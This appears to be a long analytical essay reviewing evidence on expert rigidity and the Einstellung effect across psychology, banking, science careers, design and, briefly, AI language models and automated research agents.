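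Dane proposed a theory and did not test anyone, but other accounts present the theory as a finding. An online reference entry, *Cognitive entrenchment*, claims that Dane "demonstrated" that experts often underperform novices on creative or flexible tasks in their own field. The entry also lists conditions under which "the effect is strongest", as if someone had measured the effect under each one.

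The psychologist and author Adam Grant is more accurate in a passage quoted in the Quotewise collection. He writes that Dane "finds" that people become more entrenched as they gain expertise, but he also says that Dane points to studies of bridge players and accountants. The bridge study is weaker evidence than the passage suggests, because the experts still outplayed the novices.

### Health workers and the pressure to perform

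Trinh tested a different explanation for experts' inflexibility. Experts have a reputation to protect, so they may want to look competent and avoid trying anything they might do badly. Psychologists call this a performance goal orientation. People with a learning goal orientation want to improve their skills, and the same person can have both. Trinh predicted that experts with a stronger performance goal orientation would be less flexible, unless they were also humble or keen to learn.

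The participants worked for a large health organisation in the American Midwest and averaged almost 19 years' experience. They rated their own expertise and adaptability, and colleagues they had nominated rated them too. In a separate test of learning flexibility, they ranked four ways of responding to each of eight situations, such as starting something new. People who gave the same ranking every time scored zero. After Trinh removed incomplete responses and people with too few consistent ratings from colleagues, 57 participants remained.

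The table gives the change in each measure of flexibility for each extra point on a seven-point scale of expertise, adjusted for sex.

| | Learning flexibility (0 to 1) | Own rating of adaptability (1 to 7) | Colleagues' rating of adaptability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of expertise | −0.07 | +0.36 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Colleagues' rating of expertise | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) | +0.80 |

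People who considered themselves experts also considered themselves adaptable, but they gave slightly less varied answers on the ranking test. Colleagues who considered someone an expert also rated that person as highly adaptable. Expertise was therefore linked to more flexibility, less flexibility or no difference in flexibility, depending on who did the rating.

Trinh thought the ranking test might be the most accurate measure because it is harder to give a flattering answer. But the test favours people who change their approach from one situation to the next, and a nurse who always analyses the situation first may have a good reason to. The result also depends on people's ratings of their own expertise, which barely correlated with their colleagues' ratings (0.10). The colleagues' ratings may not be much better, because their scores for humility and adaptability correlated at 0.91, which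 suggests that they formed one general opinion of each person and applied it to every question.

The evidence for Trinh's own explanation is also mixed. People who rated themselves as experts cared more about performing well. People who cared more about this tended to rate themselves as less adaptable, but their colleagues tended to rate them as more adaptable. Trinh then tested 18 combinations of measures to see whether humility or a wish to learn changed this pattern. Six gave a positive result at a 90% confidence level. If the tests were independent, we would expect about two by chance, but they shared much of their data.

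Trinh acknowledged that the study is exploratory, and it provides little evidence about Dane's theory. It did not measure schemas, how much people's work varied or how much attention they paid to other fields. Each participant answered only once, so the study could not show anyone becoming less flexible. Participants rated their own expertise 6.4 out of 7 on average, so there were few novices to compare with the experts.

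Dane expected experts at the same level in the same field to differ in entrenchment if one had more varied work or more interests outside the field. Trinh overlooked this when she looked beyond his theory, arguing that it would make such experts equally entrenched, which is not what happens. Her alternative is still worth taking seriously. A doctor might understand a new treatment but keep using the old one because she does not want colleagues to watch her learn. To others, this would look like entrenchment, and varied work might not change that.

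### Bankers on bank boards

Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016), in *When Experts Become Liabilities*, followed 1,307 American community banks from 1996 to 2012 and counted how many directors on each board had spent their careers mainly in banking. They expected these directors to be a disadvantage when a bank faced great uncertainty.

Almandoz and Tilcsik report in LSE Business Review's *Experts on corporate boards* (2016) that, across all the banks, the proportion of bankers on a board had no clear relationship with survival. But among banks that faced high uncertainty, those with a higher proportion of bankers were more likely to fail. Uncertainty meant that the bank was growing quickly, lent to unusual kinds of customers or had intense local competition. The result held after adjustments for the mix of professions on each board and for how likely each bank was to have many bankers as directors.

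Some accounts leave out the condition of uncertainty. For example, European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* says that boards with many experts were more likely to damage a company's chances. But Almandoz told the magazine that entrenchment "may be functional in stable environments", because it allows faster and more accurate decisions.

The study is reasonable evidence that boards full of bankers can be dangerous in uncertain conditions, but entrenchment is only one of three explanations that Almandoz and Tilcsik suggest. Experts might also be overconfident, and other directors might defer to them too readily. *Listen to the non-experts* (2016), an article from Almandoz's business school, IESE, attributes these explanations to interviews with 73 bank chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. Some interviewees mentioned the "baggage" of a banking career,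 which sounds like entrenchment. One banker boasted that every deal is doable if you know how to structure it, which sounds like overconfidence. A chief executive said that directors who respect each other's egos "won't really call each other out".

Entrenchment, overconfidence and unspoken doubts would all produce the same failures, so we can't tell them apart from figures on failures. A bank might lend too much to builders because its directors could not imagine house prices falling, because they trusted themselves to choose the safe builders, or because the lawyer on the board kept quiet about his doubts. In the last case, the directors need not be inflexible, since they might have changed their minds if he had spoken.

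The result can be consistent with Dane's expectation that a dynamic environment reduces entrenchment, because he was writing about the environment in which experts work and learn, while Almandoz and Tilcsik measured the conditions that a bank faced. Directors could have formed their ideas during decades of steady lending and first faced uncertainty on the board. A better test of Dane's claim would compare directors who had spent their careers in volatile markets with those who had spent them in calm ones. If Dane is right, the directors from volatile markets should do less harm when conditions become uncertain.

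### Evidence about schemas themselves

Trinh wrote in 2019 that no study had tested Dane's two solutions or quantified cognitive entrenchment in organisations. In 2026 there still seems to be no direct measure of entrenchment. Trinh's survey measured opinions and response styles, and Almandoz and Tilcsik measured careers and bank failures. The earlier experiments on chess, bridge and baseball measured moves, scores and answers. Rigid schemas could explain the results in each case, but none of these studies observed the schemas themselves.

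Writers nevertheless describe entrenchment as an established cause. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) says that experts fail to produce novel ideas because "highly entrenched mental models" direct their attention to familiar solutions, and cites Wiley's 1998 paper. Wiley's baseball results are consistent with that explanation, but she did not measure how stable her participants' knowledge was.

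*European CEO* uses a medical example in a similar way. A 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that heart patients were less likely to die if they entered hospital during a national cardiology conference, when thousands of specialists were away. The magazine suggests that experienced cardiologists may habitually use intensive treatments. That is possible, but the doctors who stayed behind may have differed in other ways, and the death rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

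Measuring the stability of a person's schema directly would take at least two observations of that person. Researchers could ask accountants to sort fifty cases into groups and explain the groups, then repeat the exercise a year after a major change in the law. An accountant who still grouped the cases by the old rules would show a stable schema. The law has to change because otherwise the same answers might only mean that the groups were still correct. The researchers would then have to check whether the accountants with the most stable groups also made the most mistakes under the new law, which is the connection on which Dane's theory depends.

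Evidence on attention outside the field is also indirect. European CEO describes a 20-year study in which Philip Tetlock compared specialists with people who had broad interests. Those with broad interests made better long-term predictions and were more likely to change their beliefs when they saw new evidence. Dane would expect this, but nobody assigned them to read more widely, so they may have developed broad interests because they were already open-minded.

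### Routine and adaptive expertise

The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki had already proposed two kinds of expertise in 1986. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change them or invent new ones.

Two bakers with the same years of experience may make equally good bread until they move to a town in the mountains, where dough rises faster. The one who knows that lower air pressure lets the gas expand more will shorten the rising time. The one who has only memorised how long to leave the dough will leave it too long, and his bread will be worse.

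In *Developing Adaptive Expertise for Navigating New Terrain*, Grotzer, Forshaw and Gonzalez contrast adaptive expertise with "classical" expertise, by which they mean deep knowledge of one field. Unlike routine experts, their classical experts understand the principles of their subject and revise their ideas when results surprise them, as the second baker would. But the three researchers warn that routines can make even these experts rigid. They also use "adaptive expertise" for the ability to learn new fields, which goes well beyond adapting a familiar method.

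Hatano and Inagaki's distinction and Dane's theory both imply that years of experience alone don't determine flexibility, and that varied work should help. But Hatano and Inagaki thought experts stay flexible by understanding why their method works, whereas Dane looked to their current work and attention. If the second baker spent ten years making one loaf in one place, Dane's theory implies that he would become entrenched. Hatano and Inagaki's distinction suggests that he could still work out what to do in the mountains if he remembered why his method works.

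The two accounts also suggest different results for a routine expert who moves to a changing environment. Dane's theory implies that the expert's schemas will become less stable. But an expert who doesn't understand why a method works may learn only that it has stopped working. Bohle Carbonell and Dailey-Hebert note that dynamic environments are more difficult to navigate, so some people may do badly or give up before they become more flexible.

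Grotzer and colleagues report research in which expert scientists revised their theories more flexibly in response to data, although not all experts did so and some novices were flexible without deep knowledge. These findings conflict with a simple trade-off between expertise and flexibility, but they fit Dane's account and Hatano and Inagaki's, since both expect experts to differ. To test whether understanding protects people from entrenchment, researchers would have to identify who understands the reasons for a method before they change the task. Calling people adaptive experts only after seeing them adapt doesn't explain why they adapted.

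## Do experienced scientists miss approaches from outside their speciality?

Laboratory experiments can't imitate the thirty years a scientist may spend on one kind of problem. Economists and management scholars study such careers through records, including papers, citations, contest entries and grant reviews. These records cover thousands of people working on real problems, but they don't show approaches that nobody tried.

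A chemist might spend ten years improving a catalyst while physicists develop a technique that would have solved her problem in one. She may never have heard of the technique, she may have read about it without connecting it with her catalyst, or she may have decided that learning it would take too long. Her publications would look the same in each case, but only the second resembles the Einstellung effect. The chess experiments could separate these possibilities with an extinction problem, in which the familiar solution no longer works, and a player who was asked for the shortest mate lost nothing by changing his answer. Scientists can lose years by changing their approach, and nobody can rerun their careers with the old approach removed.

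### What it costs to change direction

Established scientists' work tends to have less impact when they move far from their previous research. Researchers call this the pivot penalty and usually attribute it to the expertise, professional contacts and reputation that the scientists give up. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) looked for a similar penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little of these to lose. Applicants changing discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who got in were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptionally successful papers.

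The disadvantage was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline. The study rightly calls this evidence only suggestive, since applicants with such a letter have probably already done some work in the discipline. Admissions committees may judge newcomers too harshly, although their lower graduation rate suggests that the committees had some reason for doubt.

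Habits formed over a long career can't explain a penalty that affects people who haven't started their careers. At least part of the penalty probably comes from the difficulty of entering a field without its training or contacts. A professor who has watched colleagues struggle in a new area therefore has a sensible reason to stay in her own, even if she knows the new area has better methods. Staying for that reason doesn't mean she has a blind spot. But the difficulty of switching fields could indirectly cause one, because a scientist who has decided never to leave her speciality has little reason to read about others and may miss a technique she could have used without moving.

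Staying close to earlier work can also reduce a scientist's influence. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied scientists during the rise of deep learning, in which programs learn from data through many layers of simple connected units. It measured how similar in meaning each scientist's new work was to their earlier work. Scientists who stayed close to their earlier work published more, both before and after 2013, the year the study gives for the change. After 2013, however, their papers ranked lower in citations, and the gap grew over the following decade. The further scientists moved, the more influence they had, yet most moved only a moderate distance.

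Most of these scientists apparently could have had more influence by moving further from their earlier work, but their choice may not be a blind spot. They would also have published less, and someone who needs regular papers to keep a job or a grant could reasonably prefer not to move. Citations also depend on fashion. After 2013, moving away from earlier work often meant moving towards deep learning, where a mediocre paper may have attracted more citations than a good paper on an older method because many more people were working on the subject and writing about it. The scientists who moved may also have been more able or better connected.

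The timing also weakens this result as evidence that experts overlooked deep learning. Few people in the field can have been unaware of it in the decade after 2013, so those who kept to older methods were probably cautious or unconvinced. If experts did overlook deep learning, they did so earlier, when it was available but unfashionable, and later citation patterns cannot show why.

### When new results flood a field

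The collapse of the Soviet Union let researchers see what happens when a field suddenly speeds up. Soviet mathematicians had been very strong in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, but their government had largely prevented them from publishing abroad or talking to foreigners. When the restrictions ended, mathematicians elsewhere received many new results in those subfields and far fewer in others.

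*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) used this event to compare specialists with generalists. The study followed the work of 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union until 2000, all of whom had published at least four papers in the 1980s. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics, while generalists were the 10% who had spread their papers most widely. Because productive people have more chances to publish in several subfields, the study also matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar publication records before the collapse.

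They then measured how specialists' output changed relative to generalists' after 1989 in the subfields where the Soviet contribution had been greatest, and subtracted the same change in the subfields where it had been smaller. The subtraction removes anything that affected specialists in every subfield, such as a shift in the kind of work journals accepted. They counted each person's papers, weighted the count by citations, and separately counted papers among the most cited 5% of their year.

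Generalists did better where the field was moving slowly, and specialists gained the advantage where it sped up, as Teodoridis and colleagues had predicted. They name the Einstellung effect as a drawback of specialising but argue that it matters less when new ideas keep appearing within the speciality. Specialists in a slow field gradually use up the good combinations of familiar ideas, while generalists can borrow from elsewhere. When a field moves fast, generalists struggle to keep up with several subjects at once.

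The result goes against the fear that specialists will be the last to adapt, and it fits Dane's view that a changing environment helps to keep experts flexible. But the Soviet results were a change that favours experience, because a specialist in integral equations suddenly had many more theorems on the subject to read and could understand them sooner than anyone else. This is more like giving a chess master a book of new positions than like changing the rules of bridge.

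Teodoridis and colleagues found that specialists became more sought after as collaborators where the field sped up, and generalists where it was slow. Good collaborators lead to better papers, so the difference in output between specialists and generalists may have come partly from the help each group could attract, and not only from what its members noticed or missed.

We would expect to find a blind spot in the slow subfields, where specialists did worse. But if mathematicians never learned another subfield's methods, a familiar solution can't be what stops them from using those methods. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician quoted in the study, lacked information. He had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

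The study's "generalists" were not very general either. A mathematician who divided ten papers equally between two subfields would score 0.29 on the study's measure of breadth, just about enough to count as a generalist. The generalists were all theoretical mathematicians, so the comparison provides little evidence about approaches from a different science.

### Outsiders who solve posted problems

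Contests for scientific problems bring in people from much more distant fields. InnoCentive, a company that the drug maker Eli Lilly helped start in 2001, publishes problems for anonymous firms. Anyone can enter, and the firm awards a prize if a solution meets its criteria. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) covers 166 of these problems from 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had already attempted most of them, some for years, and outside entrants solved 49.

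Some of the winners came from unexpected fields. One firm could not understand the significance of an abnormality it had seen in a research programme, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the firm. A protein crystallographer, who worked out the shapes of proteins and would not normally deal with toxicology, solved the problem with methods common in her field.

To find out whether distance from a problem's field helped in general, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted solutions. They received 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Entrants rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). The researchers controlled for the hours entrants had spent, their familiarity with similar problems and the fact that they had chosen to enter.

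Each step away from an entrant's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, or about 22% over the whole scale. The study's statistical model normally gives changes in probability, so the figure may mean 3.3 percentage points, which would be a larger effect. Either way, the evidence is thin. The result was on the edge of statistical significance, and it weakened (p = 0.11) when the analysis left out the 36 people who had worked in teams. The unadjusted correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09.

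The average entrant was also not much of an outsider, with a distance of 2.9. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that distance would stop helping beyond some point, but their data could not show this, because people who felt too far from a problem may never have entered. Entrants who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win, so the typical successful outsider may have been a specialist in a neighbouring subject, with a method the firm's scientists did not use.

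A weak advantage for outsiders doesn't necessarily show that insiders were blocked, because there are two simpler explanations. One is the number of people who try. Each problem attracted about ten submissions on average, and fewer than one submission in twenty won. Suppose each outsider has a 5% chance of solving a problem, while the firm's best specialist has a 30% chance. If ten outsiders work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. Solved problems attracted 16.8 submissions on average, compared with 7.0 for unsolved ones. We would expect this if the number of attempts matters, although easier problems may also have attracted more submissions.

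The other explanation is how the problems reached the contest. A firm has no reason to offer a prize for a problem its own scientists have solved, so the insiders' successes never appear in the data. Comparing entrants with each other avoids part of this difficulty, because all of them were outside the firm. But entrants from the problem's field were probably trying methods that the firm's specialists had already tried without success, while entrants from other fields had new ones to try. That gives outsiders an advantage on the leftover problems even if insiders had no blind spots.

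The outsiders' methods also give reason to doubt that they were freer from habit. Only 27.5% of winners said they had searched for a solution from scratch. The others had relied at least partly on solutions that they or other people had already developed. The crystallographer used the method she knew, as a blocked expert does, and it happened to suit the problem. In the contests, having many people with different habits may have mattered more than having people without habits.

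Jeppesen and Lakhani begin their paper with the search for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton advised the British authorities that only astronomical methods could work, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. Harrison was an outsider to astronomy but an expert in clocks. As the story goes, Newton had thought of other methods but ruled them out. People who decide which research to fund can make the same error of judgement.

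### How reviewers score new ideas

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) reports an experiment at an American medical school on how expert reviewers judge proposals near to and far from their own work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues collected 150 short proposals for research on endocrine diseases, which affect the hormone system. They randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

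Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between a reviewer and a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Scores were roughly one point lower for the closest pairs than for the most distant, and the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6 points. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the difference must have come from their closeness to the proposals, not from the proposals' quality.

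This harshness towards nearby work is surprising if specialists favour familiar approaches. Boudreau and colleagues think it arises because experts notice more flaws in work close to their own. They found no sign of rivalry, since reviewers were no harsher on the proposals closest to their own work than the general trend would predict. The closest experts also seemed better at telling the strongest proposals apart, though nobody could check their judgements because the true quality of a research idea is unknown.

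To measure novelty, the researchers counted how many pairs of keywords in a proposal had never appeared together in the PubMed database of medical research. This part of the analysis used 689 scores for proposals from within the university, where the researchers had information about the authors. A straight-line estimate put the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one, after adjusting for topic, the author's publications and the proposal's length. However, scores rose with novelty at first, and the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals.

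Reviewers may therefore undervalue very unusual ideas. Or the reviewers may be right, because unusual combinations of subjects might fail more often. Boudreau and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but argue that if the ideas were simply riskier, scores for novel proposals would have varied more than they did. That isn't a strong argument, because reviewers could agree that an idea is poor, or could all fail to see how well it might turn out.

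Reviewers who worked close to a proposal's subject did not mark down novelty noticeably more than reviewers who worked far from it. If deep knowledge of a subject made people reject new approaches to it, the closest reviewers should have marked novelty down the most. However, the test could have missed a modest difference. It also could not compare experts with beginners, because the reviewers were all accomplished researchers, with an average of 101 publications.

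Reviewers also can't overlook an idea that is on the page in front of them. They acted like the chess specialists who considered the right pawn advance and rejected it, not like the players whose eyes stayed on the smothered mate. Still, a reviewer's judgement can affect what other scientists try. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that authors abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects, along with the lines of research behind them. A whole field could therefore neglect an approach that several of its members had thought of.

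### Do the field studies agree with the experiments?

In chess, a familiar solution lowered the performance of every group of experts, but the more skilled players missed fewer of the better moves. The field studies give some support to the second finding. Specialists benefited when their subject moved quickly, and the reviewers who knew a subject best were no more hostile to novelty than other reviewers. Outsiders had an advantage only in the contests, where most of the problems were ones that insiders had already failed to solve.

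None of the three studies compared experienced people with novices. The generalist mathematicians had published at least four papers, about 65% of the surveyed contest entrants had doctorates, and the reviewers who knew least about endocrine disease were leading researchers in other parts of medicine. The studies are therefore evidence about which kind of expertise helps, but they can't confirm or contradict the experiments in which knowledgeable people did worse than novices.

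The effect sizes are also hard to compare. When a familiar mate was available, chess experts' performance fell by about three standard deviations of playing strength. The closest and most distant reviewers differed by less than half a standard deviation, but that was a difference in the scores they gave, not in skill, and the lower scores may have been more accurate. In the contests, the odds of winning were perhaps a fifth higher for solvers entirely outside a field than for those inside it.

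We should expect a smaller effect in real research than in the laboratory, even if experts are blocked just as easily in both. Psychologists choose problems in which a familiar solution hides a better one, whereas a scientist's output also reflects many problems without this trap. If one problem in twenty contains a trap, and the trap cuts her chance of success on that problem from 100% to 20%, her overall success rate falls by four percentage points. A study of careers could easily miss a loss of that size, though it would matter a great deal if that problem were the most important one. Nobody has measured how often problems with such traps occur in research.

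## What weakens the effect?

From early on, Luchins tried to prevent the effect, mostly without success. In 1950, he and Edith Luchins published new attempts and described the earlier ones as on the whole "quite ineffective". Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for running experiments, reprints the passage on its website.

### Warnings

One early attempt to weaken the effect apparently worked. Luchins told volunteers who had practised the long method "Don't be blind", and more than half of them then found the short one, according to *The Einstellung Effect*, a post on the curiosities website Futility Closet. That would be a large improvement, since fewer than 20% of practised volunteers normally found it. But the post doesn't give the number of people who heard the warning, and it puts the problem after the extinction problem, whereas in the 1942 series it came before. Crooks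 and McNeil also mention that the warning helped, so it probably did, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The warning gave the volunteers a reason to look for a better method, which was a single addition or subtraction.

Teaching people about the effect beforehand seems to do less. *Two text-based interventions on rigid problem solving in the water jugs test* (Wind, 2013) tested whether reading a definition of the effect, or a story whose main character experiences it, helps people solve water-jar problems. The 76 participants read their text as part of an apparent reading test, then solved the problems on a computer. Neither text made a significant difference to any measure of success. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit, and presenting the text as a reading test may have kept people from connecting it with the jars. Still, most people learn about the effect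 this way, by reading about it some time before they need it.

### Real jars at a sink

In one of their 1950 experiments, the Luchinses gave people real jars and fluid instead of numbers on paper. Shulman summarised the results as "not very successful". The Luchinses blamed the attitudes to arithmetic and problem solving that people brought with them.

*Einstellung defused* (2011) reports the opposite result in two experiments. Participants who solved the problems with jars at a sink were significantly less likely to persist with the long method than those who worked on paper. Visuospatial skills (how well people can picture and handle shapes and spaces) predicted how much the sink group persisted and how long they took, but predicted neither for the paper group. Using the sink therefore seems to have turned an arithmetic exercise into a different kind of task.

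The sink also made the long method more work. On paper it takes a few seconds of subtraction, but at a sink the solver has to fill the biggest jar and pour from it three times. People may have looked for a shorter way because the long one was tedious, a motive Shulman thought the paper version lacked. This would not explain the 1950 result, though, because those volunteers had real fluid too. An experimenter could test the explanation by making the long method equally tedious on paper, for example by asking people to draw every pour.

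### Time and breaks

Rokeach, who found that time pressure strengthens the effect, varied how long people had to wait between seeing a problem and writing down a solution. The groups with the shortest wait were the most rigid. A compulsory pause might therefore help, but simply allowing more time may not, because the chess players had no time limit and still gave up within seconds.

Psychologists call setting a problem aside and coming back to it "incubation". Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, pooled the experiments and found a benefit overall, although some individual studies had found none. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, combined 195 results from 52 studies and estimated the average benefit at 0.39 standard deviations, which means an average person who took a break would do better than about 65%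 of people who did not.

Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped most with divergent thinking, such as listing as many uses for a brick as possible, and less with word and picture puzzles that have one right answer. A missed checkmate is more like the puzzles. People also gained more when they had worked on the problem longer before the break, which suggests that breaks don't replace effort.

A more basic problem with using breaks against the Einstellung effect is that people take a break when they are stuck, and someone with a good-enough answer doesn't feel stuck. A Candidate Master who has found the smothered mate thinks he has finished, so someone else would have to ask him to leave the problem and look at it again later. Dane's untested suggestion that experts spend more attention outside their field avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on their noticing that they need help.

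### Examples in engineering design

Engineers study a related effect called design fixation, in which designers who have seen an example solution reuse its features and produce a narrower range of ideas. In these studies the experimenter supplies the example, so the effect does not depend on years of habit. Design fixation is useful here because researchers have tested remedies on professional designers and design teachers.

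For *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues ran an experiment at a 2008 workshop on innovation. Most participants were engineering professors, and many taught or studied design. They had 45 minutes to think of as many ways as possible to shell peanuts without electricity, with a prize for the most solutions. The analysis covered 31 people in three groups. Nine saw only the problem. Twelve also saw a poor example, a petrol-powered press that crushes the shells, doesn't separate out the nuts and would be costly to make locally. Ten saw the same example and got help in the form of a description of what the device had to do, some analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation.

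| Measure | Effect of seeing the example | Effect of adding the help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different ideas | fewer (p < 0.02) | no significant difference |
| Share of the example's features that people reused | higher (p = 0.02) | lower (p = 0.08) |
| Share of designs with a petrol engine | higher (p = 0.05 across all three groups) | lower (p of about 0.08) |
| Number of energy sources | no significant difference | higher (p = 0.09) |

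The professors were clearly influenced by an example whose faults they had the training to see. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Linsey and colleagues conclude that the help reduced fixation, but none of the differences between the group with help and the group without it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The help also included a list of energy sources to copy from, which partly explains the result for energy sources. The group that never saw the example still had the most ideas, so not showing the example worked better than trying to undo its influence.

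Linsey and colleagues also review earlier experiments on instructions, which had conflicting results. Ward and colleagues told people to avoid solutions similar to the examples, but their solutions resembled the examples about as much as those of people who weren't told this. When Chrysikou and Weisberg described the example's faults and told people to avoid them, the effect disappeared. Naming the faults seems to work better than a general instruction to be different, perhaps because people don't know which of their ideas came from the example. The professors in Linsey's own study only partly recognised the example's influence.

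Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) reviewed 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* and concluded that avoiding examples altogether would be a mistake. People who saw examples produced fewer categories of idea, and more of their ideas resembled the examples, but their ideas were also more novel. Those who copied more tended to have better solutions. The gains were largest when people saw a single, uncommon example. Sio and colleagues suggest that an unusual example leads people deep into a part of the problem they would not otherwise have explored. If so, an unfamiliar example may help more than asking for fresh thinking, although copying can only help if the example is good, and Linsey's was deliberately bad.

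Averages in this research hide large differences between studies. *Inspiration and fixation* compares 25 experiments with a similar design and finds that their methods and results vary greatly. The evidence is also mixed on whether training protects people. *Design Discipline, Education, and Differences in Perceptual Processing Determine Design Fixation*, a poster on a continuing project, reports that final-year students fixate less than first-years, which resembles the chess result, but that mechanical engineers fixate more than product designers.

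### Why a warning may not help an expert

Luchins's volunteers started looking for another method only after he warned them. The chess players were already looking for one because the experimenters had asked for the shortest win, so telling them to keep an open mind would only have repeated an instruction they believed they were following.

Experts also have reasons to discount a warning. Their first idea is usually right, so reconsidering it usually wastes time. A doctor who reconsidered every diagnosis of a common cold would see fewer patients and rarely change her mind. Experts may also underestimate the risk, as the strong players did when they guessed how often their peers would miss the better move.

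Removing the familiar solution helped the chess players. A team could do something similar by forbidding its usual method for an afternoon to see what else its members come up with. Like the instructions that helped the designers, this tells people what to avoid. But someone first has to recognise the usual method as a habit, and the afternoon is wasted if that method is the best one. Losing the usual method also doesn't always help, since most of Luchins's practised volunteers stayed stuck when the long method failed.

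### Does an AI assistant supply a second view?

A colleague with different habits, or an AI assistant, might suggest a method that an expert overlooks. The assistant helps less if it tends to overlook the same methods as the expert. Suppose each misses the better method on 40% of problems. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it on only 16% of problems. If the assistant learned the subject from the same papers and misses it on exactly the same problems as the expert, both will miss it on 40%.

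Researchers have looked for signs of mental set in language models, but the best-known tests are now old. In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) collected 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Each has 16 clues that the solver must sort into four groups, and some clues seem to belong in the wrong group. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did much worse than the show's contestants, and showing it up to ten solved puzzles first did not help. A low score alone doesn't establish fixation, because the model might also have lacked the general knowledge the puzzles need.

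*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the water-jar one. In a problem such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add up the left side and subtract 3. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the sevens cancel, so the solver can just add 5 and 9. Three models got six problems of each kind, with and without the other kind first. If the models behaved like Luchins's volunteers, getting the longer problems first should have made them slower to use the shortcut. Instead, GPT-4o's score on the shortcut problems rose from two out of six to four. With instructions to reason step by step, it scored four either way. The number of steps it took did not change.

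When told to reason step by step, the models took three steps instead of one, which Haq and colleagues still interpret as a mental set. But the models did so whether or not they had seen the longer problems first, so the instruction explains the extra steps. With only six problems in each condition, the experiment is weak evidence either way, and much stronger models have since replaced all the ones it tested.

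### Anthropic's automated researchers

A more recent study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared AI agents with people on real research problems. The paper first appeared under the stronger title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

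Five agents worked on each problem at once. Each one read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could see one another's results. On each of three to five tests, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

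A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve the model on every test. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

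Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also had about 150 attempts at each problem, and the study reports the best one. If 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score by three points, the best score would still be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues add that their volunteers may not be the strongest researchers in the field. They present the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

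The headline figures also exaggerate the agents' lead over human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the best method from each run with the average of all the human ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

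Chen and colleagues' study did not test for fixation. The researchers may have done worse because a familiar method kept them from thinking of a better one, or because nobody gets a training method right without trying it. The study had no equivalent of an extinction problem to distinguish these explanations. It did not compare people with more and less experience, so we can't say whether experience helped or hurt. Chen and colleagues could have tested for fixation by forbidding half of the researchers to use the standard method for each behaviour and checking whether that half had better ideas.

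The agents' choices are better evidence of whether they offer a second view. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on published work. On what the study calls power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour one answer over another. An expert who asked these agents for an unfamiliar approach would mostly have got the one that dominates the literature.

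This may not be fixation, because the technique may be popular for good reason. On two other behaviours, the agents switched techniques when a different one scored better, unlike the blocked chess players. People also tend to stop once they have a method that works, but the agents kept trying because their instructions required it. An assistant that makes 150 attempts may therefore help people avoid settling for a good-enough answer, even if its ideas are conventional.

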